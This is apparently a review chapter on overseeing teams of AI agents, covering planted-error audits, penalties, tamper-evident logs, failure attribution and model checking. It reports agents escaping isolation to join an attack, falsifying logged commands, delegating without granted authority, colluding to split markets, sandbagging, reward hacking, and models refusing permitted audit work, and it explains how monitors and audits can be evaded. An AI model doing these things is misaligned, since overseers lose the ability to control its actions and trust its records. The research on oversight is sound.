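In 1972, the economists Alchian and Demsetz asked how a firm should pay the person who monitors its workers. They favored having the monitor own and run the firm, since an owner who keeps the profit loses money when workers are idle. An AI reviewer can't own a company, so this solution doesn't apply to it directly. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, the working version of a 2012 article in the *American Economic Review*, objects that even a human owner may not bother to check, because by the time the owner could verify the effort, the worker has already made it, and confirming it only means having to pay.

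Rahman introduces his alternative with the example of a restaurant that Ann owns, where Bob counts the till each night and reports whether the money matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

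So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will get him paid unless he counts the money.

Many organizations already do something similar. US airport security staff project images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see who hands them in, and stores hire mystery shoppers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online jobs, includes images whose quality is already known.

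Rahman also has an answer to the endless chain. Suppose Bob finds a shortcut that no test could distinguish from careful counting. That shortcut must reveal missing money as reliably as counting does, so Ann can let him use it. She only needs to prevent shortcuts that some test could detect.

The scheme fails if Bob learns when Ann has taken the money. In the invoice team, the lead shouldn't plant the errors, because it could warn the reviewer to keep the queue moving. The finance officer's staff could plant them, using a record that none of the agents can read.

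### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that checking an invoice costs the reviewer $c$, that a share $p$ of invoices contain a planted error, and that missing one costs the reviewer $L$. A reviewer that checks everything pays $c$ per invoice. One that approves everything unread loses $L$ on a share $p$ of them, or $pL$ on average. Checking therefore pays when

$$pL\ge c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad L\ge\frac{c}{p}.$$

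If a check costs 10 cents and 5% of invoices contain a planted error, the penalty for missing one must be at least 0.10/0.05, or $2. If the company plants half as many errors, it must double the penalty. The $2 minimum assumes that a reviewer always finds the error when it checks. If it finds only 80% of errors, checking prevents fewer penalties, so the minimum rises to $2.50.

The reviewer can avoid this penalty more cheaply by blocking every invoice unread, so false alarms need a penalty too. If blocking a good invoice costs the reviewer $F$, a reviewer that blocks everything loses $(1-p)F$ on average. Checking is the better choice if

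$$F\ge\frac{c}{1-p}=\frac{0.10}{0.95}\approx 0.105,$$

or about 11 cents. This is much less than the penalty for a miss because good invoices are much more common, so a reviewer that blocks everything pays it nearly every time.

Rahman gets the same proportions using rewards. With the cost of checking as the unit, the monitor receives $1/p$ for correctly reporting planted misconduct and $1/(1-p)$ for correctly reporting good work. When $p$ is 5%, the rewards are 20 units and 1.05 units. A monitor that checks earns 2 units on average and spends 1, while a monitor that always gives the same answer earns 1 on average and spends nothing. Both net 1 unit, so slightly larger rewards make checking the better choice.

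The 11-cent figure is right only if the company learns the truth about every invoice the reviewer blocks. It might learn this for only a few, such as repeat orders that a clerk has already confirmed. If those make up 5% of the total, the penalty for wrongly blocking an invoice also has to be $2.

### What an agent can lose

The $2 can influence the reviewer only if the reviewer tries to keep it. A language model has no savings, and a copy that starts each invoice with an empty context has no record of last week's penalty. The harness can put a running score in the prompt, but the score will affect the model only if the model tries to score well.

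Other consequences help even if the agent is indifferent to them. A company can take away a careless reviewer's permission to approve large invoices, send it fewer tasks, or replace it. Each of these reduces the amount of money that careless reviewers handle, but replacement doesn't help if the new reviewer is a copy of the same model with the same prompt.

For these measures, the company needs enough tests to tell a careless reviewer from an unlucky one, rather than a penalty large enough to deter. Suppose it plants 10 errors a week and removes any reviewer that misses three or more. A reviewer with a 10% chance of missing each error will reach that limit in about 7% of weeks, while one with a 50% chance will reach it in about 95%.

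Retraining goes further, because it changes the model and so every later copy. A company that rents its model from a developer may not be able to retrain it.

The last option is a deposit that the agent's owner, a person or company, forfeits when the agent fails. The penalty deters the owner, who minds losing the money and can choose a better model or write a better prompt, but the agent improves only if the owner acts.

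### How much supervision to buy

In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) assumes that agents do respond to rewards and asks how many agents to employ, how strongly to reward them and whether to add a supervisor. The article, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, consists of proofs and numerical simulations.

In Ray's model, $n$ identical agents choose how much effort to make, and an effort of $e$ costs an agent $\tfrac12 ce^2$. The designer can't observe anyone's effort, only a noisy measure of the team's total output. The variance of the noise is $G(n)\sigma^2$, where $G$ rises faster and faster as the team grows. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a share $b$ of the measured output. Agents also dislike variable pay, to a degree $r$, for example because a very low payment could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down. If output sells for $q$ per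 unit, the best share is

$$b=\frac{q}{1+rc\,G(n)\,\sigma^2}.$$

With a team of fixed size, noisier measurement therefore calls for weaker rewards. Ray's main result is that this changes when the designer can also choose the size of the team. The designer should then respond mostly by changing the number of agents. If $G$ is a power function, $G(n)=An^\gamma$, the best share becomes

$$b=q\,\frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma},$$

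which doesn't depend on the noise, the cost of effort or the dislike of variable pay. With $\gamma=2$, for instance, $b$ is always half of $q$, and if the variance quadruples, the designer should halve the team. For the other noise functions Ray allows, the share still falls as noise rises, but by less than it would in a team of fixed size.

A supervisor in this model pays to reduce the noise by monitoring the team. It does so because its own income depends on the same measure, and less noise makes that income steadier. For a team of fixed size, a supervisor is worth hiring when the noise is moderate, because an automatic measure is good enough when there is little noise and motivating the supervisor costs too much when there is a lot. When $\gamma=2$ and the designer can choose the team size, Ray's formula implies that a supervisor is worth hiring only if it more than doubles the best team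 size.

This doesn't solve Juvenal's problem, because Ray's supervisor can't lie. It can be lazy, which makes the measurement less precise, but it has no way to report that a bad invoice is good. The model is also a poor guide to safety. A company worried about fraud would hardly want its auditor to do less, yet Ray treats $r$ as a preference for safety and finds that a stronger preference leads to less monitoring, because the designer shrinks the team and a small team needs less supervision. In the model, $r$ measures dislike of variable pay, which is different from wanting to prevent an irreversible mistake.

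### Separating the rule-makers from the judges

Ray's designer sets the terms and the agents respond. Agents that belong to different companies have no common employer to do this. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose to govern them with three branches:

- Agents make the rules for each job, such as its budget, deadline and quality standard. They vote by ranking all the proposals, and software looks for blocs of agents with suspiciously similar rankings.
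- Software carries out the rules, which take the form of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run as written and that anyone can read.
- People judge breaches. Every agent traces back to a human owner, who puts down a deposit and can lose it.

Each branch limits the others. Before a new rule takes effect, software checks it against a constitution that only people can change, and rejects it if, for example, it exceeds the budget. An agent must file a tamper-evident record of its work before anyone evaluates it, so it can't change its account afterwards. A panel of at least five people can freeze work and order penalties, but can't make job rules or carry them out. Agents can't change how the system calculates their reputations, which affect their pay and their chances of winning the next job.

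Safeguards apply to the panel too. Its members put down deposits, which two-thirds of the panel can vote to take away. They can't judge cases involving their own agents, and no member may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row.

A deposit deters cheating if the chance of detection, multiplied by the amount forfeited, exceeds the gain. If the system detected half of all thefts and took the whole deposit each time, an owner's deposit would have to exceed €36,800 to deter their agent from stealing €18,400. Deposits this large would keep many honest owners out.

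Running so many institutions is also expensive. With Ruan and Zhang's default settings, the system would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would have to adjust the settings to keep it solvent. The system also relies largely on trust for one group of guardians, the four clerk agents that register members, run the debates, brief the voters and turn approved proposals into contracts. Code limits what the clerks may do, but the threat analysis assumes that all four are trustworthy.

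AgentCity is still a proposal. Ruan and Zhang registered 23 predictions for a main experiment with 200 agents, including that agents would comply better with rules in contracts than with rules in prompts. When they described the design in April 2026, the experiments were still running, and they called all their claims hypotheses. Ruan's companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), argues more broadly that no single agent should plan, carry out and evaluate its own work. It illustrates the design by following a cross-border financial settlement through the three branches.

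Ruan and Zhang cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that people comply better with rules they made themselves than with identical rules imposed on them. Niranjani, Kumar and Phan Xuan, in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules that AI agents worked out by deliberation with rules that an outside program found by evolution. Over 180 simulation runs, the evolved rules did significantly better when agents had to act together for a common benefit, but neither kind improved trading between pairs. Agents might still obey their own rules more willingly, but these results are a reason to test those rules against rules from elsewhere.

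### Fining sellers that divide a market

An experiment with competing sellers provides direct evidence that enforced rules can change what agents do. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) publish the rules as a governance graph, which lists the states an agent can be in, the evidence that moves it from one to another, and the consequences. A seller starts as active, can be warned, fined or suspended, and can return to good standing. One program looks for violations in public market data. Another applies the penalties, making only the moves in the graph and logging each one.

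As with planted errors, deterrence depends on the chance of a penalty and its size. If $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding in a round, $p$ the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and $S$ the expected loss from that penalty, collusion doesn't pay when

$$pS\ge\Delta\pi.$$

In the experiment, two agents ran firms that sold the same two products. Every round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and their prompts told them to maximize long-run profit. Anthropic's sellers had colluded by matching prices, but the danger here was that each firm would take one product and leave the other to its rival.

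Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash play against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 games under each of three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion and dividing the market, and warned that someone might be monitoring. In the third, the program enforced the graph, with fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit. The researchers scored each game from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialized and dominated a product beyond what ordinary competition would produce.

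| Result | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Games with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairings of models. The prompt had mixed effects. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

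The threat of a fine alone usually didn't make the firms follow the rules. The program took action at least once in 81 of the 90 games, and in total it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm, because the pattern hadn't lasted long enough.

The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the program penalized specialization and market dominance, and the score measured the same two things. Each firm also received a notice every round with its status and advice to diversify across products to recover. A firm could lower its score by following this advice without competing any harder. The drop in profits would be better evidence of competition, but some of it came from the fines.

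The comparison with the prompt has a similar problem, because the firms under enforcement received new feedback every round, along with advice on what to do, while the others saw the same text throughout. Sending the notices without the fines would show how much the fines contributed. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a fixed prohibition can fail when breaking it is profitable, and that agents instructed to seek profit respond to a system of warnings and fines.

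It provides less evidence about agents that check others. The sellers' monitor was a program that applied fixed formulas to public data, so nobody had to give it a reason to check carefully. No public data shows whether a reviewer has read an invoice carefully. A company could plant errors to find out, then apply the same steps of warning, restriction and suspension to a reviewer that misses too many.

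### Late penalties and agents that learn the test

In games where the program took action, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average. Such a delay does limited damage in a long game, but it would be more serious for the €18,400 payment, which someone has to stop before it settles. A panel of five people might also need longer than the waiting period to decide. Ruan and Zhang address this by letting software freeze suspicious work immediately, before the panel considers it. Penalties are better suited to small, repeated failures such as careless reading, and the company still needs vetoes to stop individual payments.

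Agents may also learn to satisfy the measure without doing what it is meant to encourage. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that sellers could get around fixed thresholds, for example by specializing slightly less than the program penalizes. They also suggest using the penalties to retrain agents, but haven't tested this. Training an agent to maximize profit after fines would favor collusion that the program doesn't detect if it is more profitable than competing.

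A reviewer could exploit planted errors in the same way. If every planted invoice has a changed account number, the easiest way to pass is to check only the account number. The company should therefore vary the errors, basing some on frauds it has suffered and including cases where the account is correct but the goods never arrived. The software that releases payments also needs a list of the planted invoices, hidden from the agents, so that it never pays one that all three miss.

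## Records, tracing failures and the person who answers for them

Before a company can fine, restrict or retrain an agent over a bad payment, it has to know which agent was at fault. It can learn this from the log if the log is detailed enough.

### What the log has to hold

Suppose the invoice team has no software gate and €18,400 has gone to the fraudster. The log for that invoice might read as follows, with every entry falling in the lead's twelfth term:

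| Entry | Agent and role | Whose grant | What it saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 3, lead | Finance officer's, up to €25,000 | Invoice | Assigned the invoice to worker B |
| 2 | Agent 5, worker B | Lead's, up to €20,000 | Invoice, purchase order, supplier's email | Proposed payment, and told the lead that an email confirmed the new account but that it couldn't verify the sender |
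| 3 | Agent 3, lead | Finance officer's | Entry 2 | Told the reviewer that the supplier had confirmed the account |
| 4 | Agent 6, reviewer | Finance officer's, to approve | Invoice, purchase order, entry 3 | Approved the payment |
| 5 | Agent 7, auditor | Finance officer's, to freeze | Entry 4 | Let the waiting period run out |

The visible error is the reviewer's approval, but the trouble began when the lead dropped the worker's warning.

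The log records the agent, role and term because roles pass between agents. Each grant of authority can be traced back to a person. Entry 4 should include the exact amount and account number so nobody can later dispute what the reviewer approved.

The column showing what each agent saw takes up the most space, but without it the reviewer would seem to have ignored the warning in entry 2, which it never received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 failures from Who&When, an older benchmark that records only what the agents wrote. In at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, also records each agent's full input, the raw logs of its tools, and the team's prompts and code.

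### What a hash chain can and can't show

An agent that can write to the log may also be able to alter it. In a hash chain, each entry carries a digest, or fingerprint, computed from its own text and the digest before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the function that computes the digest, and the double bar means joining the two pieces. If the lead later rewrites entry 3, the stored $h_3$ no longer matches. If it replaces $h_3$ as well, $h_4$ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

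An agent with write access to the whole log could change an entry and recompute all the later digests in a moment, so the company needs to keep a recent digest where no agent can change it, for example by sending one to the finance officer every hour. An agent could also delete the last few entries and leave a shorter but valid chain, but checking the log against the saved digest would reveal the deletion.

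A chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since the harness wrote them. The lead's misleading note in entry 3 would pass every check, and so would a log missing events that nobody recorded. In Jing's test, simultaneous writing lost records, but a chain built from the surviving ones would have passed too.

The company needs a record other than the log to find missing entries. The bank statement has a line for every payment, so a payment with no log entry would stand out. The executor could also refuse to pay until the approval is in the log. Neither check would reveal a message the lead sent to the reviewer through an unrecorded channel.

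Penalties also depend on these records. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an October 2026 working paper by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, who model an agent that can break a rule and then try to hide it. Rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if three conditions hold: the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't tell in advance which actions will be audited, and the penalty is large enough. More frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators a stronger reason to hide theirs. If a company audits more and finds less fraud, the fraud may therefore be better hidden. Gans and Holden have not tested this on real agents.

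### Naming the agent and the step

Researchers call the task of finding which agent caused a failure, and at which step, failure attribution. It helps to know what kinds of failure to look for. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts study 150 records of agent teams at work. From these they developed MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in three categories. A model then applied the list to 1,642 records from seven systems:

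| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not noticing that the task is finished, ignoring the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, guessing instead of asking |
| Checking the work | 24% | Wrong checks, incomplete checks, stopping too early |

The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shares have probably changed. The kinds of failure are still useful, especially those in the last row. Many checkers made only superficial checks even though their prompts asked for thorough ones. One approved a chess program that compiled but didn't follow the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall goal raised that system's success rate by 15.6%.

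Withholding important information, which is what the lead did in entry 3, made up less than 1% of failures. But Cemri and colleagues point out that it is easy to confuse with other kinds of failure. If a fact goes missing, one agent may have withheld it, another may have ignored it, or the harness may have dropped it from the context.

MAST classifies what went wrong, while Who&When tests whether a model can name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 220 failures in TraceElephant. These are the average results when the investigating model also knew the correct answer to the team's task:

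| What the investigating model had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| The full record, and the ability to rerun the team | 67% | 33% |

Recording everything nearly doubled the chance of finding the right step, but the model still missed it about two-thirds of the time. It did a little worse when it wasn't given the correct answer, which a company investigating a disputed payment often won't have.

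Chen and colleagues used models that are now old, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. But all the methods compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) are still markedly worse at identifying the step than the agent. These include the paper's new method, which identifies the step more accurately than earlier ones on both parts of Who&When. On some of the longer logs, the new method also became less accurate at identifying the agent.

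### Why there may be no single culprit

Tracing a failure is hard partly because people disagree about the right answer. Before they discussed the hard cases, the experts who labeled TraceElephant reached an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on at which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Their rule was to choose the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. A mistake doesn't count as decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it. The lead's note in entry 3 therefore isn't the decisive step, because the reviewer was supposed to check the account number. If the auditor was supposed to check it too, the decisive step is entry 5. Because the answer depends on the job descriptions, a company that has written them vaguely can't identify the culprit from the log.

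The rule is also a poor guide to repairs. If the finance officer corrects only the auditor, the lead will go on dropping warnings. She would do better to list every agent that contributed to the payment or could have stopped it. This is closer to counterfactual responsibility, which several agents can have at once.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations, and finds that models do well when they answer several times and the scoring allows for more than one view. *Who&When Pro* tries to remove the ambiguity by creating failures with a known cause. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then injects an error, a method that produced 12,326 failed runs. *DeFA* (2026), which tests another attribution method on 300 of these runs, reports that some still have more than one acceptable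 answer.

### An investigation of 1,300 transcripts

A person can read a five-line log in a minute, but the agents mentioned earlier that organized themselves on a shared message board left far more to read. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, and in July 2026 about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million board entries, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They used roughly $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI gave them free.

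The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the researchers estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They traced a sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that they had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified at least one command, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The falsified commands the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out successful tampering elsewhere. A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified commands, because those entries were already false when they were recorded.

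The investigators also found that one agent had given out hundreds of assignments, and that the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the first agent. No person had given that agent authority over the others. If a log had recorded who granted the authority for each directive, that field would have been blank for these assignments, and a program could have flagged them immediately.

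Three people couldn't read this much text, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis. METR calls these agents often unreliable and describes three problems:

- They made mistakes that took time to find. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summary failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated the problem.
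- They might have lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies but isn't confident that it would have.

METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Its researchers checked what they could by hand, which was hard because the analysis agents had written well over a thousand pages.

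### How well AI audits AI

METR's doubts led Hall and Thompson to measure how much misconduct AI auditors catch (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026). They tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on transcripts in which METR's human reviewers had already labeled the misbehavior. When the auditors were set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a test) and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability). Researchers had produced most of the sandbagging by telling a model to underperform, so an agent that sandbags on its own might be harder to catch.

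A false-alarm rate of 5% is a serious problem when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor that catches 80% of these will flag 80 of them, but it will also flag 495 of the 9,900 transcripts without sandbagging. Only 14% of its flags will be correct, and it will miss 20 cases.

The same auditor can give a good estimate of how common the problem is. It has flagged 5.75% of the transcripts, and someone who knows its error rates can work backwards:

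$$\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}=\frac{5.75\%-5\%}{80\%-5\%}=1\%.$$

This agrees with Hall and Thompson's conclusion that AI auditors are very useful for measuring how often agents misbehave but not for catching every case. But the estimate is sensitive to the error rates. If the false-alarm rate on the company's own transcripts were 6%, the auditor would flag 6.74% of them and the same calculation would give 2.3%, more than twice the true figure.

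A company also needs a model that will do the job. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they used METR's wording to keep the results comparable. They have only begun to study whether a model fairly audits other models from the same company, as in METR's case.

### Duties without an owner

Someone has to act on what an auditor finds. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for that person in AI developers' published rules. The group, which includes researchers from the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI, used public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and current law to describe a typical developer that uses AI agents to write its own code. It then applied three methods from industries such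 as aviation and nuclear power for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works.

Four duties in the documents had no named owner: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risks and summarizing them each quarter, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. California law requires the risk assessments and summaries. Four safeguards, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, had a named controller, but the documents didn't identify who writes the policies behind them. One named role could expand a model's use before an audit was complete, but no role had stated authority to reduce it.

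These are gaps in public documents. Although Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have assigned the duties privately, an outsider can't tell whether anyone is responsible for them.

The owner of a duty can also act too late. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, OpenAI's monitor reviewed about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but around 30 minutes afterwards, when the new code may already be in use. Carlucci and colleagues also describe how safeguards can weaken together. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff delete alerts that never caught anything, and the reviewers' workload grows. Each change seems reasonable but reduces the margin for error. Their evidence is about how things are supposed to work, so they can't say how often this happens.

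They want developers to name the missing owners or explain why none is needed. They also want regulators to require regular figures on how the safeguards perform, such as the response time to alerts, the number and age of exceptions, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. Since some of these figures could help an attacker, the public would get summaries and a designated auditor would get the full data in confidence.

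The invoice company could start with the same asymmetry. The finance officer can raise the lead's limit to €25,000, but the company should make it just as clear who may lower it while she is asleep.

### When overseeing wears people down

The finance officer may still be unable to do the job she has been named for. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities it requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill to judge it and no longer know what is going on when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, arguing that operators become less prepared to take over as machines do more of the work.

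Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careless approval even easier.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on studies of automation, chatbots and coding tools, and presents the loop as a possibility. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supports part of their argument with a direct test, which observed 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. The participants stayed busy running tests and inspecting results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. This shows that people can oversee agents badly while trying to do it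 well, but not that they get worse with time, which is Mitchell and colleagues' central claim.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, since tired people don't read explanations carefully either, and an explanation can bias its reader. Carlucci and colleagues similarly argue that a code reviewer who reads the agent's account of a change tends to confirm that account instead of judging the code independently.

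They recommend that developers build agents that ask for approval less often but at more important moments, present related actions together, and have the person record a judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation. Companies that use agents should schedule breaks, share long shifts, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Companies should also plant errors to see whether the overseer notices, much as Rahman's restaurant owner does with the till. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are workplace surveillance, which a company could misuse to judge employees' performance. Users may also dislike a system that slows them down.

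For the finance officer, the easiest of these changes is to the screen where she decides held invoices. It could show her the invoice, the supplier's record and the worker's original message, and reveal the reviewer's opinion only after she has entered her own. Mitchell and colleagues also say that an overseer shouldn't benefit from approving the work. If the company pays the finance officer a bonus for settling invoices on time, someone else should decide the held ones.

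## How to check that a hierarchy works as designed

The finance officer can judge one held invoice, but that doesn't tell her whether the whole team follows its rules. To find out, the company has to state the rules precisely enough for a program to check them. Five rules cover most of what it wants from the invoice team:

1. Each term has at most one lead.
2. No agent approves its own proposal, directly or through another agent.
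3. Every payment traces back to a valid grant from a person.
4. The lead changes at least once every 50 invoices.
5. At least three agents could have stopped each payment.

### Writing rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. Rule 2 becomes

$$\Box\,\forall i,b.\;\big(\mathit{approved}(i,b)\rightarrow\neg\,\blacklozenge\,\mathit{proposed}(i,b)\big).$$

Here $\mathit{approved}(i,b)$ is true at the moment someone approves invoice $i$ on agent $b$'s judgment or unchecked word, and $\mathit{proposed}(i,b)$ is true at the moment $b$ proposes paying it. The square means "at every step", $\forall$ means "for every", the arrow means "if … then", $\neg$ means "not", and the black diamond means "now or at some earlier step". The formula forbids approving an invoice on the judgment or unchecked word of an agent that proposed paying it. The agent's word is included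 to cover approval through another agent, as when a reviewer approves only because the worker assured it that the account was right.

Rule 4 is about the future:

$$\Box\,\forall a.\;\big(\mathit{lead}(a)\rightarrow\Diamond_{\le 50}\,\neg\,\mathit{lead}(a)\big).$$

The white diamond means "now or at some later step", and the subscript sets a deadline of 50 invoices.

Rule 2 is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. One log entry can be enough to show that the team broke it. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as every genuine supplier getting paid. No finite log can show that the team broke this requirement, because the payment might still come after the log ends.

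Rule 4 is a safety property because it has a deadline, so a log can show that an agent broke it. Without the deadline, it would be a liveness property, and no log could show a violation, since an agent that had led for 10,000 invoices might still step down at the next one. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) points out that a program can check such deadlines by looking only at past events. Checking a rate, such as the share of false alarms in the past month, requires a richer language that can count.

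Rule 5 is different from the others because it concerns what the agents could have done, and a log records only what they did.

Translating a rule from English into a formal language is often the hardest part. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and called this step the bottleneck. On one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A mistranslated rule is dangerous because the checker may report that the team follows the intended rule when it doesn't.

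### Proofs about the rules

A proof covers every case that the rules allow. If each of the seven agents votes at most once per term and a lead needs at least four votes, rule 1 holds, because two leads in one term would need eight votes. Ibrahim and Li's theorem gives a similar guarantee for rule 3. Mohsen and Naumov's algorithm can check rule 5 if the company gives it an accurate graph of the team's decisions.

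These results cover only the rules, which the software may not follow. If the harness restarts and loses the record of an agent's vote, the agent could vote again and the team could end up with two leads. A proof also doesn't show that a reviewer's judgment is sound. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends using formal methods for the predictable software around the model, such as to verify that no agent passes on more authority than it has, but not for the model's open-ended reasoning.

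### Model checking

In model checking, a program explores every state that a simplified version of the system can reach. If it finds a state that breaks a rule, it lists the steps that led there. The engineer doesn't have to predict what a language model will do. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), a tool called AgentVerify treats the language model as a component that might give any answer, and checks what the surrounding program would then allow.

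This is a good way to find faults that depend on timing. For example, an invoice worker might propose a payment, become lead through rotation before the reviewer checks it, and then assure the reviewer that everything is in order. Each step is allowed, but a tester might never try them in this sequence.

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) used model checking to improve plans written by a language model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 descriptions of 48 jobs for teams of three to seven agents, and it wrote a plan for coordinating each team. A model checker called TLC then searched each plan for faults such as deadlock, in which no agent can proceed. When TLC found a fault, Claude received the steps that led to it and revised the plan.

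Thirty of the 48 plans passed at the first attempt, including only 4 of the 16 hardest. All 48 passed after at most four revisions, and each final check took less than a minute, even for a plan with 7.7 million states. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 revisions. In six cases, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the number of messages it expected, but a failed tool call had made another agent send one more.

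Xia and colleagues then had agents carry out 15 of the jobs, using both plans that had passed and plans that hadn't. Checking the plans cut the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%. It didn't eliminate them because the agents received the plan as a prompt and could take its steps in the wrong order. The researchers also compared four ways of running all 48 jobs with GPT-5 mini, an older model:

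| How the agents coordinated | Runs that got stuck | Runs that met every objective |
|---|---|---|
| Software handled all coordination | 4.5% | 44.7% |
| Checked plan in the prompt, with a monitor that blocked messages and resource requests outside it | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| Checked plan in the prompt, without that monitor | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Free chat without a plan | 32.6% | 29.3% |

A company that measured only deadlocks would have chosen the strictest arrangement, which deadlocked least often but left much of the work unfinished because it couldn't adapt when a tool failed.

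Xia and colleagues checked only safety properties, since a reviewer may have good reason to keep rejecting work. Model checkers can also test liveness properties, such as whether every task eventually completes or fails. TLC verified this property for the agent-team design described in *PANDA* (2026). The result relies on fairness assumptions, roughly that an agent able to act will eventually do so, which a language model that stalls forever would break.

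The size of the model also limits the result. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, checked five protocols that agents use to call tools or delegate work, and found 33 violations of their 11 security principles. Many of these were gaps in a protocol rather than breaches of its rules. For instance, the A2A protocol doesn't stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received. The models contained only two or three agents, so finding no violations wouldn't show that a team of seven was safe. A violation can also come from a mistake in the model, so Zheng and Zhang replay the steps on working software to confirm it.

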